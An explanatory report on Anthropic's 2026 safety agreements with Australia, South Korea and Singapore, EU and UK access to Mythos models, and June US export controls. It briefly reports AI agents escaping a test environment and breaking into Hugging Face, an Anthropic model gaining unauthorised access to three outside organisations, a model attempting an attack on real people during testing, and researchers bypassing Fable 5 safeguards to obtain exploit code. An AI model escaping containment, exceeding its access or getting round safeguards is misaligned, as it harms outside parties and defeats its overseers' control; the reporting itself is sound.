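The MOU commits no money. Anthropic separately announced A$3 million in Claude credits, divided among four research institutions. One of them, the Australian National University, said Anthropic had donated A$500,000. The university planned to give computing students access to AI tools. Credits are useful to a university, but they can only buy Anthropic's own product, and they introduce future programmers to Claude.

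One critic told AAP, the Australian news agency, that Australia needed "real funding" and should not rely on an MOU that isn't legally binding. He also said it would not be enough for Anthropic's models to be safe if those of Google and OpenAI were not. The second objection is harder to answer with voluntary agreements, because other companies would have to agree to them. According to the brief, Australia was open to arrangements with other leading AI companies.

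### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 17 or 18 June 2026. According to DigitalToday, the idea came from a February meeting between Amodei and science minister Bae Kyung-hoon at a summit in India. The Korea AI Safety Institute is to work with Anthropic on evaluating models and autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The work includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

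The institute and Anthropic will also study Claude's safety and potential misuse in Korean. Anthropic acknowledged in its India announcement that AI models still perform better in English than in other languages. If the same is true of a model's safeguards, a request that Claude refuses in English might succeed in Korean, and testers who work only in English would miss it. The Korean institute is well placed to look for such failures, and the results would matter to both Anthropic and the ministry.

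The two sides agreed to look for AI vulnerabilities, including in the financial sector, and to share information about cyber threats. The ministry also wants to analyse how AI changes cyber attack and defence. Anthropic separately offered access to Claude for up to 60 university researchers working on subjects such as AI safety and evaluation. The ministry had already set up cooperation with Nvidia, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so Korea depends less on one company's goodwill than a country with a single agreement does.

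Singapore's MOU came four months later, when Anthropic opened its office there. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann signed it with Chng Kai Fong, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). Under the MOU, Anthropic and Singapore's AI safety and assurance bodies are to hold technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. Anthropic also offered Economic Index data and help with AI skills.

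Incident response had become urgent by then. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the software repository Hugging Face. K. Shanmugam, a senior minister in Singapore, later called on AI companies to report such incidents promptly. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, replied that the company would share information as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves Anthropic to decide what is responsible.

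Mann justified the MOU by saying that when Anthropic trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are". This is a good argument for letting outsiders test models before release. But Sellitto said at the same event that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models. Its institutions can still learn a lot from testing released models, but customers will already have access to any dangerous ability they find.

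### How the four agreements compare

The Australian column below is based on the signed text. The other columns are based on official summaries, company announcements and press reports, so those agreements may cover subjects missing from the table.

| | Japan | Australia | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Ministry of Science and ICT | Ministry of Digital Development and Information |
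| Evaluation | Exchange of methods and best practices | Technical exchanges with the AI Safety Institute | Korean-language safety tests, red-teaming of agents | Exchanges on evaluation and testing standards |
| Cyber security | Not mentioned | National security risks in general | Vulnerabilities and threat information | Security and incident response |
| Economic data | Not mentioned | Economic Index | Not mentioned | Economic Index |
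| Money committed | No stated sum | None in the MOU; A$3 million in credits announced separately | No stated sum | No stated sum |
| Published joint results in these sources | None found | None found | None found | None found |

South Korea's agreement is the most specific about what the partners will test. Japan's is the narrowest, but it has had the most time to produce results. By early December 2026 it had been in place for more than 13 months, and Singapore's for less than two months. Most statements about the agreements date from around the signing, when there could be no results to report, so they are weak evidence about what has happened since. Governments can also test Claude without an MOU, as Britain did when it published its 2024 test results three months before signing one.

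On 20 May 2026, OpenAI signed an MOU with Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, which Anthropic later dealt with too, and committed more than S$300 million (about US$235 million), according to the ministry's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026). The main project is an applied AI laboratory, OpenAI's first outside the United States. The company also plans to create more than 200 technical jobs in Singapore over the next few years. At the exchange rates of the time, its commitment was worth more than 100 times Anthropic's Australian credits.

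The Singapore Economic Development Board noted that OpenAI had given no timeframe for the S$300 million. It would come to S$60 million a year over five years, or S$30 million a year over ten. Much of it may pay for staff and premises that OpenAI would have wanted in Singapore anyway, since it had run its Asian headquarters there since late 2024. Anthropic is also spending money on its Singapore office but has not published a figure.

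The stated purpose of the money is to strengthen Singapore's AI industry, so the amount doesn't show how closely the country can examine OpenAI's models. But in a few years anyone will be able to check whether the laboratory is running and whether the 200 jobs exist, whereas Anthropic could satisfy its promise of technical exchanges with a handful of meetings.

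## Government access to Anthropic's models in Europe and Washington's limits, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than most human experts. The company offered it only to vetted organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first testers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until September, and in June the US government temporarily barred all foreigners from the newest version.

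### The EU's wait for Mythos

In July 2025 Anthropic announced that it would sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments on transparency, copyright and safety that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing the code did not determine who in Europe could test Mythos. The EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, had no enforcement powers until 2 August 2026.

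Since that date the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, the AI Office can request documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can request access to the model and evaluate it.

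In the spring, the EU could request access to Mythos but not require it. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that once the new powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

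Commission officials had already visited San Francisco at the end of May, and that weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. A source close to the talks told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree terms for secure access. According to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one open question was how much access Anthropic could gain to EU systems while European bodies used its model. The concern was reasonable because an agency that uses Mythos to search its own networks for flaws might reveal those flaws to Anthropic, which runs the model.

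On 10 September, more than three months after the offer, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency may use it only for defence and did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration ENISA had, and a version with stricter safeguards could give different test results.

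Neither side has said much about the reasons for the delay. Regnier spoke of "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic, and the company declined to comment. American export controls account for 18 days and probably more, since Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first. The EU also needed time to arrange secure access. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, but by then the EU may have been able to reuse arrangements it had worked out for Mythos, so comparing the two delays could be unfair to Anthropic.

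It is also unclear how much the AI Act helped. Anthropic made its offer two months before the AI Office's powers began, and the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. ENISA joined a company programme for defending software, which is different from a regulator checking whether a model complies with the law. Regnier's statement did not mention access for the AI Office.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies when she first discussed the requests with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

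In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified Anthropic and OpenAI as recipients of the requests. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concerned two incidents from the summer, including one in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. If the Act does cover them and the companies' answers also fall short, the Office could evaluate a model next, although The Next Web put the Office's enforcement team at only 36 people.

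### Britain's early access and the refusal in September

Britain's institute had been testing Claude since 2024, and in April it published results for the preview version of Mythos. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 65%.

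The institute also helped test Fable 5 before its launch in June. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards so that Anthropic can offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers spent thousands of hours on those safeguards and found no method that broadly bypassed them. That total includes work by the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's staff, so it doesn't show how much access the British testers had.

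By July the institute was testing Mythos 5 itself. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how the model had attempted an attack on real people during one of those tests. The institute could evidently publish findings unwelcome to Anthropic.

| Version | Britain's AI Security Institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tested it and published results in April | No active access by early June |
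| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Testing by July | Access confirmed on 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No access before release | No access as of mid-September |

Anthropic has not explained why it went further with Britain. The institute had experienced testers and an existing relationship with the company, while the EU was still working out how to use the model securely. The published British test also used a simulated network, so it did not raise the same concern about what Anthropic might learn about real government systems. The institute also cannot issue fines, and a company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to testers who depend on its cooperation than to a regulator that could use the results against it.

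That dependence became a weakness in September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations before release but not to the British institute. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

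The Next Web suggested that Anthropic's next launch would show whether this was an exception or a policy. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Two refusals look more like a policy, though Anthropic has not described them as one. In mid-November, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) said that the institute's access to unreleased models had been under threat.

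Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In that view, foreign institutes that depend on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The timing fits this view, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 less than three months after the US government restricted its predecessor. But the formal restrictions had ended by September, and no publicly known order required Anthropic to exclude the British institute. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that the British institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, which, if he is right, makes American testing alone a poor substitute.

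### The US export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to them. The order applied to every country and to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

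Foreign nationals on Anthropic's research staff in London and Zurich therefore could not use their own company's newest models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the ban also covered foreign governments. It therefore applied to the British institute that had just helped test Fable 5. European customers' Irish contracts did not protect them, since the terms allow such suspensions.

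A few early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept access to the April preview of Mythos after the US order, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). Constantin also reported that the order cut off ENISA. But Digital Watch reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* that an ENISA official had confirmed the agency did not yet have active access, so the order more likely delayed its access than ended it.

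The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get from other models. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result, but it named the models, so others can check it. Anthropic also trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

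The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the cloud was not an export. Most foreign customers use Claude this way, sending requests to a model on someone else's servers without receiving the model itself. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

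The controls no longer apply. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for the Mythos or Fable models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures, also lists the order as revoked. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

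Mythos 5 returned first to a group of American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other domestic and international partners. Washington thus kept some influence over foreign access after the licence requirement ended. In the spring, before the order, the White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 120, citing possible misuse and the company's limited computing power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

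When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised technical staff to work with government testers, computing power for the testers' research, and prompt notice of serious ways around its safeguards. These commitments are much more specific than the technical exchanges in its agreements with Australia and Singapore. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a transparent process set out in law and said the June order did not meet that standard.

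Restricting finished models also has limits as a safety measure. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that restricting models just before release does not slow the development of more capable ones. In its October 2026 filing for the share sale, Anthropic warned investors of political backlash. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a backlash is likely. But by then the company had already had to withdraw its two newest models three days after releasing them.

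### Cuéllar and the division of government relations

On 4 August Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer. He is based in San Francisco and reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). Cuéllar was previously a justice of the California Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution with scholars in 20 countries. He had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since January, and left to take the job. The trust is an independent body meant to keep the company to its public benefit mission.

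Anthropic put him in charge of policy, international engagement and relations with governments worldwide. That includes the US government, which had blacklisted Anthropic at the Pentagon earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its technology. The announcement does not mention Ciauri or the country heads. Ciauri probably reports to the chief commercial officer, so government relations and sales appear to have separate reporting lines.

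Cuéllar does not handle every government agreement himself. Ben Mann signed Singapore's memorandum two months after Cuéllar's appointment. Regional policy staff, such as Michael Sellitto in Asia-Pacific, probably work under Cuéllar, given his worldwide remit, but Anthropic has not published those reporting lines.

The division is least clear where a government is also a customer. Singapore's technology agency uses Claude Code, for example, while the ministry that signed the memorandum wants to discuss how to test Anthropic's models. The country head has a reason to protect the sale, and Cuéllar's staff must deal with the government's safety concerns. Anthropic has not said who decides if these priorities conflict.
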